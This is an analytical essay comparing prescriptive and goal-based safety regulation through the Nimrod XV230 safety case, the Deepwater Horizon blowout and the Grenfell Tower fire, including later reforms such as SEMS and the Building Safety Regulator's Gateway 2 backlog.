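The Nimrod safety case failed in the way that critics say checklists fail. Several organisations signed the completed document, but nobody established whether the aircraft was safe. Yet the regulation behind it was a management-based rule, which left BAE and the ministry free to decide what to examine and how to argue that the aircraft was safe, so a list of prescribed safeguards cannot have caused the failure. Critics of detailed regulation can still point to the ministry's safety procedures as a whole, which Haddon-Cave found far too complex. He also warned that complying with long-winded regulations gives people false comfort.

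Even if no safety case had been required, XV230 would probably have flown with the same flaws, as Nimrods had for years. The safety case may have made things slightly worse, because anyone it misled into believing there was a fire suppression system had less reason to think further about fires.

More specific rules would have helped in places. If the regulations had forbidden signing off a safety case with unclassified hazards, the 2004 handover would have clearly broken them. But the team could have complied by giving H73 the wrong classification, as it eventually did. A design rule could have dealt with the danger directly, for instance by requiring fire detection and suppression wherever fuel might reach a hot duct. An inspector could check that by opening a panel. However, someone has to foresee the danger before writing such a rule, and regulators often exempt equipment already in service.

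Much smaller organisations can produce the same kind of paperwork. In *Normalisation of Deviance*, the bacteriologist Hugh Pennington compared the Nimrod safety case with the food safety plan of a butcher whose meat caused a 2005 E. coli outbreak in South Wales that killed a five-year-old boy. Food law required the butcher to have a plan for controlling hazards, and inspectors passed the plan although it was false.

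### Twelve faults and Haddon-Cave's remedies

Haddon-Cave found 12 faults in military safety cases generally. He repeated them, along with his recommendations, in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to the nuclear industry. The table groups the faults and pairs them with the proposals that address them most directly.

| Faults | Proposed remedy |
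| --- | --- |
| They are too long, use obscure language, cost too much for the risks involved, and give trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones | Make them succinct, proportionate and easy to understand, with few documents |
| Consultants who may never have seen the aircraft write them, with little or no input from the people who fly and maintain it | Write them in-house, with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers |
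| Their authors assume that the aircraft is safe and set out to prove it, or write only to comply | Rename them "risk cases", and define their purpose as confirming that people are managing the risks |
| For old aircraft, they collect decades-old design documents and ignore wear and ageing | Concentrate on present hazards and on where controls are inadequate |
| They sit on a shelf once finished | Keep one accessible case for the aircraft's whole life, backed by a single register of risks |
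| Audits examine the process and not the substance | Give ownership of the case to an independent regulator |

The Nimrod's own safety case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site. Many of these complaints had already come up in Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, which heard that railway safety cases were bureaucratic, that companies relied on outside experts to write them, and that auditors followed the paperwork without checking what happened in practice.

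The government accepted almost all of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that the changes included a new military aviation authority. The armed forces kept safety cases, as he had advised, but did not rename them. The authority's manual reproduces his 12 faults as a warning, but its worked example still starts from the claim that an aircraft is "acceptably safe" for a given operation. Haddon-Cave had agreed with researchers at the University of York that a safety case should instead argue that the risks are under control.

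### Whether arguing for safety hides danger

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks safety cases have problems even when they are done well. She examined the method in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised her objections in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, an email discussion among safety specialists. Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and trust evidence for what one already believes. An engineer who has to argue that a fuel system is safe will look for its safeguards, while one who has to explain how it could catch fire will look for leaks and hot surfaces. Leveson argues that reviewers have the same bias as authors, so adding a second reader does not solve the problem.

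Leveson also objects that judging each safety case on its merits requires the regulator's staff to have enough expertise to find flaws in an unfamiliar argument about a complicated machine. Under prescriptive rules based on past accidents, they can instead compare the machine with a standard, which she expects to work better.

The assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" fits Leveson's account well, but other facts don't. QinetiQ cannot have been swayed by the argument in reports it had not read. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson cites the Nimrod as an example of a "paperwork culture" and writes that the review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Haddon-Cave did say that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" by lulling people into false security. But he believed that a good safety case would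 have saved XV230, and in 2017 he still called safety cases "invaluable".

Defenders of safety cases respond that the alternatives have problems too. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* argues that prescription alone could not have been enough after the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, and that Britain introduced offshore safety cases because Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended them, not to reduce the burden on industry. An engineer in the same email discussion as Leveson agreed with her about confirmation bias but thought it affected every kind of regulation. On a three-year rail project with 50 people, a safety case had helped him keep track of the work as staff came and went, and explain it to the rail authority.

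Another participant tried to work out where the two sides differed. Both sides agreed that a safety case cannot replace competent review and makes a strong, adversarial reviewer more necessary. They disagreed about whether writing out an explicit argument increases confirmation bias. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional group, includes a section on avoiding bias in its *Assurance Case Guidance*.

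Research has not settled whether safety cases work. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support their use, reject some of Leveson's criticisms but find the one about confirmation bias credible. They want researchers to establish what safety cases are supposed to achieve, how they achieve it, and whether they do so at a reasonable cost. Even the opinions of people who use safety cases had received little study, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). Accident records from before and after a country adopts safety cases are hard to interpret because other things usually change at the same time, as they did in the offshore industry after Piper Alpha.

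Researchers could test Leveson's main objection more directly with an experiment. They could give several teams of engineers the same design with known flaws, ask half the teams to argue that it is safe and the other half to explain how it could fail, and count how many flaws each group finds.

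## Offshore drilling rules and the Deepwater Horizon blowout

Several investigators urged the United States to adopt safety cases after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, because they thought its offshore drilling regime relied too heavily on prescriptive rules. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP had hired from the contractor Transocean. Eleven of the 126 people on board died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill to investigate the causes, and its *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) gave the most detailed account of them.

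### The regime before April 2010

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated safety. The commission concluded that this gave the agency a financial incentive to promote drilling that conflicted with its duty to make drilling safe. The agency also lacked expertise. Its New Orleans office, which supervised Macondo, had one drilling engineer to review several hundred permit applications a year.

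Many of the agency's rules were detailed equipment requirements, and most applied equally to shallow and deep wells. But the rules were never purely prescriptive. Companies also had to perform all operations in a "safe and workmanlike manner", which is close to a general duty, and to use cement that would "properly control formation pressure and fluids", which is an outcome standard.

Inspectors worked from a checklist of possible violations, known as the PINC list. They regarded it as comprehensive, although it left out some regulations.

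The Minerals Management Service had proposed a management-based rule in 1991, but left safety management voluntary after the industry wrote its own guidelines. In 2006 it reviewed 310 incidents and linked most of them to four parts of safety management, including hazard analysis. When it tried again, proposing to make these four parts compulsory, an industry group that included BP compared the proposal to a hurricane. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the group argued in September 2009 that the required record-keeping would do nothing to keep people safe.

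### Four steps to the blowout

While a crew drills a well, a column of heavy fluid called drilling mud holds back the oil and gas. By 20 April the crew had finished drilling and was preparing to leave the Macondo well, which another rig would later bring into production. Leaving meant sealing the bottom with cement, testing the seal, replacing much of the mud with lighter seawater and adding a second cement plug higher up. If the bottom seal failed after the mud was gone, the crew's last defence was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades on the sea floor.

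| Step | Rule in April 2010 | Whether the companies followed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cementing the bottom | Cement had to control pressure and reach 500 feet above any oil or gas | MMS could not tell from BP's application |
| Testing the seal | No rule required the test that mattered | BP ran the test anyway |
| Replacing mud with seawater | The upper plug had to be within 1,000 feet of the sea floor, and the crew had to watch the well continuously | MMS allowed a plug 3,000 feet down, and the crew missed signs of gas |
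| Blowout preventer | Full inspection every three to five years | No |

BP and its cement contractor, Halliburton, made the first errors. They used a gas-foamed cement that some of Halliburton's own laboratory tests had shown to be unstable. No regulation required such tests or mentioned foamed cement. BP also used fewer centralizers than Halliburton's computer model called for. These devices keep the steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. The BP manager in charge of the well objected that installing more would take ten hours, which would have cost about $220,000 at the rig's rate of $533,000 a day. BP then sent home the specialists who could have examined the finished cement, because the job had seemed to go well.

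The crew next had to do a negative-pressure test, which meant reducing the pressure inside the well and watching whether anything flowed in. If the seal is sound, the pressure stays at zero after it is bled off. At Macondo it kept rising again, reaching 1,400 pounds per square inch in the drill pipe. BP's supervisors accepted a Transocean crew member's explanation that this was a harmless "bladder effect". No such effect exists, as everyone who later spoke to the commission's chief counsel agreed.

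No regulation required the negative test or defined how to do it, as commentators often point out, but a bare requirement to run the test would have changed nothing, because BP already planned to run one. BP's engineer had put it in the plan before he asked colleagues on 17 April whether the rules required it, saying he could find nothing specific, and BP had told MMS the day before that it would carry one out. Neither MMS nor BP had given the crew a written procedure that defined a failed test. BP also had no policy requiring its supervisors to call engineers on shore about an odd result. Two senior BP managers were visiting the rig during the test, but the supervisors did not ask them. When one of the managers read the bladder theory a few days later, he replied with several lines of question marks.

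A precise rule did cover the next step, but MMS waived it. BP wanted to set the upper plug unusually deep to protect a part of the wellhead, which meant replacing more mud with seawater first. It justified the request in 40 words, and MMS approved it in under 90 minutes. The law required an alternative to be at least as safe as the normal requirement, but the official who approved BP's request admitted having no training in the equipment that was supposed to justify the change. No rule addressed the larger danger of removing 8,300 feet of mud while relying on the bottom cement as the only barrier inside the well.

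As the mud came out, gas entered the well, and for about an hour the crew missed the signs. Other work they were doing at the same time made it harder to compare the fluid going in with the fluid coming out. The rule required them to monitor the well continuously, but their training had concentrated on drilling and covered little of this later stage. They also had not heard about a near miss on another Transocean rig four months earlier.

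The blowout preventer's main parts had last been certified in 2000, so it was years overdue for an inspection that the regulations required. An MMS inspector visited on 1 April 2010 and did not mention this, possibly because the requirement was not on the PINC list. The device later failed to seal the well. However, the overdue inspection did not cause the 11 deaths, because gas was already above the device and rising towards the rig by the time the crew activated it.

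### Minor injuries and major accidents

BP measured safety mostly by counting injuries. Safety was at the top of the 2009 performance targets for the manager in charge of the Macondo well, measured by recordable injuries. The well's risk register covered only each risk's possible effects on time and cost. On the day of the blowout, executives from BP and Transocean were touring the rig. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, found that they looked into things like slipping hazards and safety harness inspections but did not probe the pressure test under way during their visit.

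A low injury rate is weak evidence of a low blowout risk, because injuries and blowouts have different causes. Workers fall on stairs every year, so better handrails soon lower the injury rate. But a crew can misjudge a cement job many times without consequence, because a disaster usually requires several other failures as well.

In March 2005, five years before the blowout, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. The refinery was subject to a management-based rule that required hazard analyses, written procedures and investigations. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigated both disasters, considers that companies can satisfy this rule by "checking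 the box" on each activity. Prescriptive rules therefore cannot be the main reason BP focused on the wrong risks.

### Three explanations for the regulatory failure

Critics of prescriptive rules think the rules gave the industry a compliance mentality. Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and rigs, described American offshore regulation as largely prescriptive and recommended safety cases, supplemented by specific rules in selected areas. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found "a culture of minimal compliance with regulations" at BP and Transocean. Its evidence was that both companies had adopted good practices in their corporate policies but had not applied them at Macondo. That shows cosmetic compliance with the companies' own policies, but is weak evidence that the government's rules were to blame.

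The evidence of a compliance mentality is better for MMS. Some of its staff noticed risks in the well's design but did not suggest changes, because they saw their job as checking specific requirements. One feared being held responsible if his advice caused problems. The regulations also required the "best available and safest technology", but MMS generally treated compliance with its other rules as enough to meet this duty, so it did little to make companies look beyond the specific rules, as it might have done.

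The commission's chief counsel put more weight on missing rules, and found that the existing ones "had little relevance" to the problems that caused the blowout. The record supports this for the cement mixture, the pressure test and the number of barriers. BP was already free to decide all three, so the finding is not evidence that looser rules would have been safer. BP's own engineering standards required a formal risk assessment of the cement, but nobody on the team seems to have raised it. Its management system also required thorough reviews while engineers planned a well, but left most risk analysis during drilling to the team's discretion. Almost every decision that may have contributed to the blowout was made during drilling.

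The commission also blamed the regulator, MMS, as too weak to make any set of rules work. MMS approved three BP applications from April 2010 that gave a cement volume equal to 26 barrels, although BP planned to pump 60 and needed far more than 26 to comply with the coverage rule. An agency that could not catch an arithmetical error in applying a simple rule would have struggled to judge a safety case. Still, the chief counsel found no evidence that corruption or other ethical lapses at MMS contributed to the blowout, and thought that simply putting more inspectors on the rig would not have prevented it.

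Missing rules and a weak regulator explain the blowout better than the detail of the existing rules does. The companies were still responsible, since the chief counsel traced every technical failure to poor management. He also warned that new prescriptive regulations would not be enough, because a regulator that adds a rule after each accident is always "behind the curve".

### Goal-based regimes in Britain, Norway and Australia

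Britain changed its approach after the 1988 disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform. A night crew started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve, and the resulting explosions and fire killed 167 people. A written permit system was supposed to prevent such mistakes, but staff often didn't follow it. Lord Cullen's inquiry found that government inspections had been too superficial to test safety management on the platform. The department responsible for the inspections also promoted oil production, much as MMS did.

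On Cullen's recommendation, Britain moved responsibility for offshore safety to a separate regulator and required a safety case for each installation. Companies must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. For example, a company might have to spend £2 million on a device that prevents an expected £1 million of harm, even though an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it.

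Norway takes a similar approach. Its regulations mostly set goals, and official guidelines point to technical standards for meeting them. A company that follows the recommended standard can normally assume it has complied, but if it uses another method, it has to document that the method is equally safe. The Norwegian industry's standard for wells generally calls for two independent barriers against a blowout. A company drilling there that planned to rely on one barrier, as BP did, would have had to justify that choice.

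Before Macondo, these regimes appeared to have a better safety record than the American one. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill reported that from 2004 to 2009, the offshore death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. But most such deaths come from ordinary accidents, which are a poor guide to the risk of a blowout, as BP's own experience shows. The regimes also differed in many ways besides the form of their rules, including the independence of regulators and the role of workers' safety representatives.

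Three incidents from around the same time suggest that goal-based rules do not reliably prevent the mistakes made at Macondo. One was a near miss in the North Sea in December 2009, which the Deepwater Horizon's crew had not heard about. As at Macondo, a Transocean crew had tested a single barrier, judged it sound and begun replacing heavy fluid with seawater. The barrier then failed, and the crew closed the well in time, losing about a tonne of mud. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board notes that British guidance for assessing safety cases did not identify standards for operations like those at Macondo, so it would not have been much help.

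In May 2010, a month after Macondo, the Norwegian company Statoil lost control of a well at its Gullfaks C platform when a hole opened in the steel casing. It took about two months to make the well safe. The Norwegian regulator concluded that Statoil had planned the work badly and that luck had helped to prevent a much worse accident. The planning was inadequate even though Norway had broad regulatory goals, a detailed industry standard on barriers and a respected regulator.

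The closest precedent was the leak at the Montara well, off Australia's north coast. In August 2009 oil and gas entered the well through badly cemented casing and leaked for ten weeks. Australian law let companies write their own plans for managing wells and submit them for approval. The official inquiry found that the operator had not followed sensible oilfield practice, and that the Northern Territory officials who approved its plans had demanded far too little. Australia's specialist offshore safety regulator handled safety cases but was not responsible for the integrity of wells. The inquiry mostly blamed the way officials had applied the law, but it also called for some minimum standards for well barriers.

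Montara is therefore strong evidence that a weak regulator can fail under flexible rules much as MMS did under more detailed ones. Australia responded by giving its specialist regulator authority over wells, but kept its goal-based approach.

### Why risk management needs firm rules

Hopkins argued more broadly in *Risk-management and rule-compliance* (2011) that the two are complementary, and that companies and regulators had let enthusiasm for risk management obscure the need for rules. An instruction to make risks as low as reasonably practicable sets a goal for a company's system, but gives very little help to a supervisor who has to decide whether to stop work. Someone should do the analysis beforehand and turn it into a rule that the supervisor can apply.

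Without such rules, Hopkins argued, even highly experienced professionals can fail to take proper account of risk. Stopping work has a certain and immediate cost, while the danger may never materialise. At Macondo, a rule might have required the crew to treat any returning pressure as a failed test and to keep the mud in the well until an engineer on shore agreed otherwise. BP relied on judgment instead. When the commission asked whether BP had a policy on calling shore for help, its representative said this was "sort of the behavior that we expect from people".

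This argument is compatible with companies writing their own rules, provided that a regulator checks that the rules exist and that people follow them. Hopkins's view has a limit, as the Nimrod case illustrates, because nobody can write a rule for a danger that nobody has noticed. At Macondo, however, the danger was familiar, and the test was meant to detect it.

### American rules since 2010

After the blowout, the government added a rule to address almost exactly the gap critics had identified. Companies must now run negative-pressure tests on certain wells, submit their procedures and criteria for success in advance, and record the results. The rule prescribes the test but leaves the method to the company. It would probably have helped at Macondo, because someone would have had to define what counted as a pass before the crew saw the readings.

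The government broke up the Minerals Management Service (MMS) and placed safety and leasing in separate bureaus. In October 2010 it made the industry's voluntary guidelines on safety management compulsory through the Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS) rule. Companies must analyse hazards, control changes to their plans, investigate incidents and have their systems audited.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board objects that SEMS requires activities without requiring them to reduce risk. On 8 March 2010, six weeks before the blowout, gas entered the Macondo well and the crew was slow to notice. BP investigated and identified the slow response, but its technical recommendations did not address it. The Board considers that this investigation would have satisfied SEMS.

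Critics in the industry made similar complaints. A drilling contractors' association called SEMS "overly prescriptive", and a committee advising the regulator thought it encouraged companies to do the minimum. But SEMS is a management-based rule that prescribes hardly any physical safeguards, so these complaints are no reason to relax rules on cement or blowout preventers.

The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) recommended a goal-based system with a limited number of prescriptive rules. The 2016 well-control rule moved in that direction. It set detailed requirements for blowout preventers and well design, and required companies to use engineering practices that reduce risks "to the lowest level practicable". The Trump administration relaxed parts of the rule in 2019 but left about four-fifths of its provisions unchanged,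 and the Biden administration tightened some provisions again in 2023.

The government has since reversed one of the main reforms. In July 2026 the Interior Department merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration, as Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*. People who investigated the old regime have warned that the merger could weaken oversight. In August the department also proposed looser rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. Companies there must keep a second rig available to drill a relief well if they lose control of the original well, and the proposal would make this optional, according to Alaska News' *Arctic drilling rule would make relief rig optional* (2026). A relief rig can considerably shorten a blowout, though not prevent one, where sea ice may keep other rigs away for months.

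### What evaluations can show

A National Academies committee concluded in *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk in the U.S. Gulf of Mexico* (2023) that companies and regulators understood and managed the risk of major accidents much better than in 2010, but that progress had been uneven and serious gaps remained. Such a review can establish whether companies have better equipment and whether auditors find working safety systems, but it cannot isolate the effect of SEMS or the well-control rule. The new rules, the reorganised regulator and the industry's own reforms arrived within a few years of each other, and all followed a disaster that cost BP tens of billions of dollars.

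The absence of another blowout like Macondo is also weak evidence. Suppose that under the old rules a blowout on that scale would happen on average once in 40 years. The chance of going 16 years without one would be about 67% if the reforms had not reduced the risk, and about 82% if they had halved it. These chances are so close that 16 years without such a blowout is little help in judging whether the reforms worked.

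Smaller losses of well control happen often enough that researchers could compare their frequency before and after a rule changes. They would have to adjust for the number and difficulty of the wells drilled. They would also need consistent reporting, which is hard to ensure if companies expect a penalty for every incident they disclose.

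## Building regulations, the Hackitt review and the Grenfell Tower fire

In 2017, England regulated building design mainly through broad goals, much as Britain and Norway regulate offshore drilling. Just before one in the morning on 14 June that year, a fridge-freezer caught fire in a fourth-floor kitchen in Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of social housing in west London. The fire spread to the outside of the building and climbed to the top in under half an hour. The fire brigade advised residents to stay in their flats, because a concrete tower normally confines a fire to the flat where it starts, and did not change that advice until almost two hours after the first emergency call. The fire destroyed the tower and killed 72 people.

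During a refurbishment between 2012 and 2016, contractors covered Grenfell Tower's non-combustible concrete walls with foam insulation and an outer layer of aluminium composite panels. Each panel had a core of polyethylene, a highly combustible plastic, between two thin sheets of aluminium. *The refurbishment of Grenfell Tower* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024), a volume of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, attributes the fire's rapid spread primarily to the choice of these panels. Moore-Bick, a retired judge, chaired the inquiry.

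### Short requirements and long guidance

In 1985 the government replaced detailed building regulations with short "functional requirements", which are outcome standards. The one that mattered most at Grenfell requires external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", given the building's height, use and position. Breger and Sapper dislike words like "adequately" in American workplace standards because nobody can measure them.

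The government also publishes guidance, called Approved Documents, on how to meet the requirements. Following the guidance is some evidence of compliance but doesn't guarantee it, and builders may comply in other ways. Approved Document B, which covers fire, offered two options for the outer walls of tall buildings. Designers could choose materials that met its specifications, or have a laboratory set fire to a full-scale mock-up of the whole wall and show that the flames stayed within published limits.

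A building control body then checked the plans and inspected the work. Developers could use the local council or hire a private firm, known as an approved inspector. The two competed for fees, so a strict body risked losing work to a lenient one. At Grenfell the council was the building control body, and in July 2016 it certified that the finished refurbishment complied with the building regulations.

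### Hackitt's diagnosis

After the fire, the government asked Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had chaired Britain's workplace safety regulator, to review the system. Her first findings, summarised in the UK government's *Interim report into the review of building regulations and fire safety* (2017), were that the system was not fit for purpose and that the industry's culture had to change.

In her final report, *Building a Safer Future*, Hackitt (2018) described a "race to the bottom" in the industry. Some people had not read the regulations or guidance, and others misunderstood them. Many put speed and low cost ahead of safety, and some exploited ambiguities in the guidance. They treated its minimum standards as "a high bar to be negotiated down". Regulators often failed to take enforcement action, and the penalties were too small to deter.

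Nobody was clearly responsible for the result either. The law placed duties on "the person carrying out the work", which was vague when a project had several layers of subcontractors. Contractors often finished the design during construction and substituted cheaper materials without recording the change. The guidance was also hard to use. Hackitt counted 1,107 pages of Approved Documents, and the 256 pages on fire referred readers to 146 other standards, guides and laws.

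Hackitt's proposed regime would cover residential buildings of ten storeys or more. The client, principal designer and principal contractor would each have defined duties, and the owner would take over responsibility when people moved in. Councils, fire services and the workplace safety regulator would form a joint authority. Developers would need its approval at three "gateways": before planning permission, before construction and before anyone moved in. They would also need permission for major changes to the approved design and would keep a digital record of the building. Once the building was occupied, the owner would regularly submit a safety case, a type of document that had not prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230.

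Hackitt wanted this regime to be "truly outcomes-based". She argued that prescriptive rules and guidance fall behind new building methods and discourage people from taking responsibility for their decisions. In the long term, the industry would write the detailed guidance itself, and government would check it and step in if the industry failed.

Hackitt's main evidence that this could work was a set of construction site safety regulations, in force since the mid-1990s, that give clients, designers and contractors similar duties. Deaths and injuries on sites had fallen since then. But workplace deaths were also falling in other British industries, so it is hard to know how much the regulations contributed.

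### Whether the rules were too prescriptive

Prescriptive law cannot have caused the fire, because the law on external walls already set an outcome standard. Hackitt knew this and proposed keeping that standard. She argued that the large volume of guidance led people to treat an outcome-based system as prescriptive.

The Inquiry likewise found that many construction professionals routinely regarded Approved Document B as a definitive statement of the law. Moore-Bick and colleagues thought this was inevitable when guidance uses prescriptive language without a clear warning. But they also found that many professionals were uncomfortable with the broad requirements and wanted to be told what to do. Many were not competent to turn a broad requirement into a choice of materials, and without detailed guidance they would have had only the word "adequately" to work from.

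The next table compares the guidance for buildings over 18 metres with what the contractors built at Grenfell.

| Part of the wall | What Approved Document B called for | What Grenfell had |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outer panels | A surface that met "Class 0" or a similar European rating, with no separate limit on the core | A polyethylene core |
| Insulation | Material of limited combustibility | Combustible foam |
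| Gaps inside the wall | Barriers to stop fire spreading, including around windows | No proper barriers around the windows, and badly fitted ones elsewhere |

The guidance on insulation and barriers was specific, but the finished wall did not follow it. Looser guidance would hardly have improved either. Someone needed to read the guidance and check the wall against it, but neither the designers nor the council did so properly.

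The guidance applied the wrong standard to the panels. Class 0 describes how a surface behaves in a fire, so a panel could qualify because of its aluminium face, whatever was inside it. Moore-Bick and colleagues say that Class 0 was never an appropriate standard for these panels, but many people in the industry believed that a panel with this rating was safe on any building. Of the Grenfell evidence, this best supports Hackitt's view, because people had a precise rule for choosing panels and so stopped asking whether the wall would burn. Still, the fault was that the guidance set no limit on the core, and a more detailed document could have included one.

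Even experts disagreed about what the guidance meant. The rule on insulation also mentioned "filler material", and after the fire some argued that this covered a panel's core. Hackitt wrote in her interim report, *Building a Safer Future*, that the panels found on many other towers did not meet the guidance on limited combustibility. The Inquiry later rejected that reading. It took "filler" to mean material such as expanding foam that plugs gaps, and found no evidence that anyone in the industry had used the word for a panel's core before the fire. If Hackitt was right, the designers broke a badly worded rule, but on the Inquiry's reading the rule did not apply to the core at all.

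The problem with Class 0 may also predate the outcome-based law. In BSR Team 1A's *Phase 2 Module 6 Written Opening*, lawyers for bereaved families, survivors and residents traced it to model byelaws of 1952, which treated cladding separately from the wall behind it and allowed the cladding to be Class 0, although Class 0 was defined differently then. Detailed law can therefore contain much the same mistake as broad law with detailed guidance.

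Some of the safety work at Grenfell was only paperwork. The written specification for the refurbishment cited an industry standard under which the outside of a building should not contain materials that burn readily, but the contractors covered the tower in polyethylene. Most witnesses involved in the design either thought they had followed the guidance's rules on materials or didn't know which route to compliance the project had taken. A fire engineering firm began a fire safety strategy for the refurbished tower but never completed it. The people involved had not done the basic work of finding out what the requirements were, and none of these failures came from spending too much time on detailed requirements.

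### The ban on combustible cladding

Many critics wanted the government to ban combustible cladding on tall residential buildings, a much simpler response than Hackitt's. RIBA (2017), the architects' professional body, had welcomed her interim report but said that the core guidance on fire safety urgently needed real changes. When her final report appeared in May 2018 without recommending a ban, survivors and opposition politicians were angry, and the government announced the same day that it would consult on one.

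Hackitt thought the problem went far beyond cladding. Her report included a diagram of the "layers of protection" in a tall building, with non-combustible materials as one option among several, such as sprinklers and multiple escape routes. A developer would choose a combination and persuade the regulator that it was safe enough. Hackitt noted that some physical measures, including non-combustible materials, inherently give more protection than measures that depend on people maintaining them. Her critics could reasonably ask why a developer should be allowed to argue for leaving out such a measure.

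The government introduced the ban in December 2018. It covers the external walls of new residential buildings, hospitals, care homes and student housing over 18 metres tall, and also applies when existing ones are re-clad. Nearly everything in the wall must belong to the top two European fire classes, with exceptions for small parts such as seals. In 2022 the government extended the ban to hotels and prohibited panels with polyethylene cores, like those on Grenfell Tower, on buildings of any height.

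Such a rule would very probably have kept the panels off Grenfell if it had existed in 2014, because a designer, a supplier or the council could have looked up the panel's fire class and seen that it failed. The insulation gives some reason for doubt, because a rule against combustible insulation did exist and nobody enforced it. But a ban with no alternative is harder to evade. The insulation rule allowed a full-scale test instead, and the insulation's makers used such tests to market it for tall buildings.

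The ban deals with only one danger. It does not ensure that anyone installs barriers around windows or that fire doors close, so a developer still has to analyse the building as a whole, as Hackitt wanted.

### What the Inquiry found

The Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, blamed decades of failure by the government and the construction industry. It also found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding and insulation. Arconic, which made the cladding panels, had test results showing that the panels performed much worse when folded into the box-like shape used at Grenfell, and it concealed the danger from customers. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, passed a full-scale fire test in 2014 after adding fire-resistant boards to the test wall, and did not mention the boards in its marketing.

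The government had received warnings too. In 2001 it commissioned a test of panels with polyethylene cores. They burned violently, but the government neither published the result nor tightened the guidance. After a 2009 fire at Lakanal House, another London tower, killed six people, a coroner recommended a review of Approved Document B, but the government had not completed one by the time of the Grenfell fire. Ministers' enthusiasm for cutting regulation helped keep the defective guidance in place. The Inquiry found that this enthusiasm had so dominated the responsible department that it ignored or delayed even matters of life and death.

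Hackitt and the Inquiry both found unclear responsibility, widespread incompetence, poor product testing and weak building control, and both wanted stronger regulators. The Inquiry was more explicit about commercial incentives, concluding that competition for customers gave building control bodies an interest that conflicted with their duty to the public. It recommended that an independent panel consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should carry out building control. Hackitt had also wanted to stop developers of the tallest residential buildings from choosing their own inspectors.

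The two reports differ most over guidance. Hackitt wanted it to set fewer fixed targets and rely more on assessment by competent people, with the industry eventually in charge of the text. Moore-Bick and colleagues argue for better detailed guidance rather than less of it. They call for a complete overhaul of Approved Document B and for revisions at least once a year. The new text should be cautious enough that people who follow it can be highly confident of meeting the law, but it should also warn them that following it does not guarantee this.

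The industry's own guidance before the fire supports both sides. In June 2014, during the tower's refurbishment, an alliance of building control bodies published a note explaining that a good surface rating does not make a material non-combustible. The safest option it listed was to use materials of limited combustibility throughout the cladding. This was better advice than the government's. But the note also told developers they could rely on a "desktop study", in which an accredited laboratory predicts from earlier tests how an untested wall would perform. The government's guidance had not mentioned this option. A year later the alliance let any "suitably qualified fire specialist" write such a study, without explaining what qualifications were suitable. Nobody used a desktop study for Grenfell's cladding, but the change shows that an industry can also loosen its own guidance.

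### The Building Safety Regulator

The Building Safety Act 2022 put much of Hackitt's plan into law. It generally covers buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high that contain at least two homes, a lower height threshold than she proposed. A new Building Safety Regulator became the only building control body for these buildings. Since October 2023, developers have needed its approval of their detailed plans before starting work on a new tower or significantly changing an existing one, including removing dangerous cladding. This approval stage is called Gateway 2.

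The regulator soon fell far behind its deadlines. The law normally gives it 12 weeks to decide on an application for a new building and 8 weeks for work to an existing one. The figures for 2025 and 2026 below come from the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data*, Sims's *“Gateway 2 approvals rise to 82%” reports Building Safety Regulator* (2026) and Loc's *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* (2026).

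| Type of application | Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New towers | Median approval time | 43 weeks | 22 weeks |
| New towers | Approval rate | 39% | 91% |
| Repairs such as new cladding | Time to a decision | 44 weeks | 33 weeks |
| Repairs such as new cladding | Approval rate | 32% | 85% |

The improvement is probably real, but the approval rates overstate it. The 91% figure excludes invalid or withdrawn applications (Smoke Control Association, *Latest data reveals rise in Gateway 2 approvals*) and covers only non-complex cases (Fire Industry Association, *Gateway 2 Approvals Rise to 82% Reports Building Safety Regulator*, 2026).

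These exclusions greatly affect the approval rate. Between 9 February and 1 May 2026, the regulator decided 323 applications of all types and approved 71% of them, according to the Smoke Control Association's *Latest data reveals delays at Gateway Two* (2026). Another 298 were invalid or withdrawn. Including those, only about 37% of the applications that left the system in those 12 weeks were approved. In the same period, 740 new applications arrived, more than the 621 that left, and 1,367 remained open. At that pace, the regulator would have needed about 26 weeks to clear its queue even if no more had arrived.

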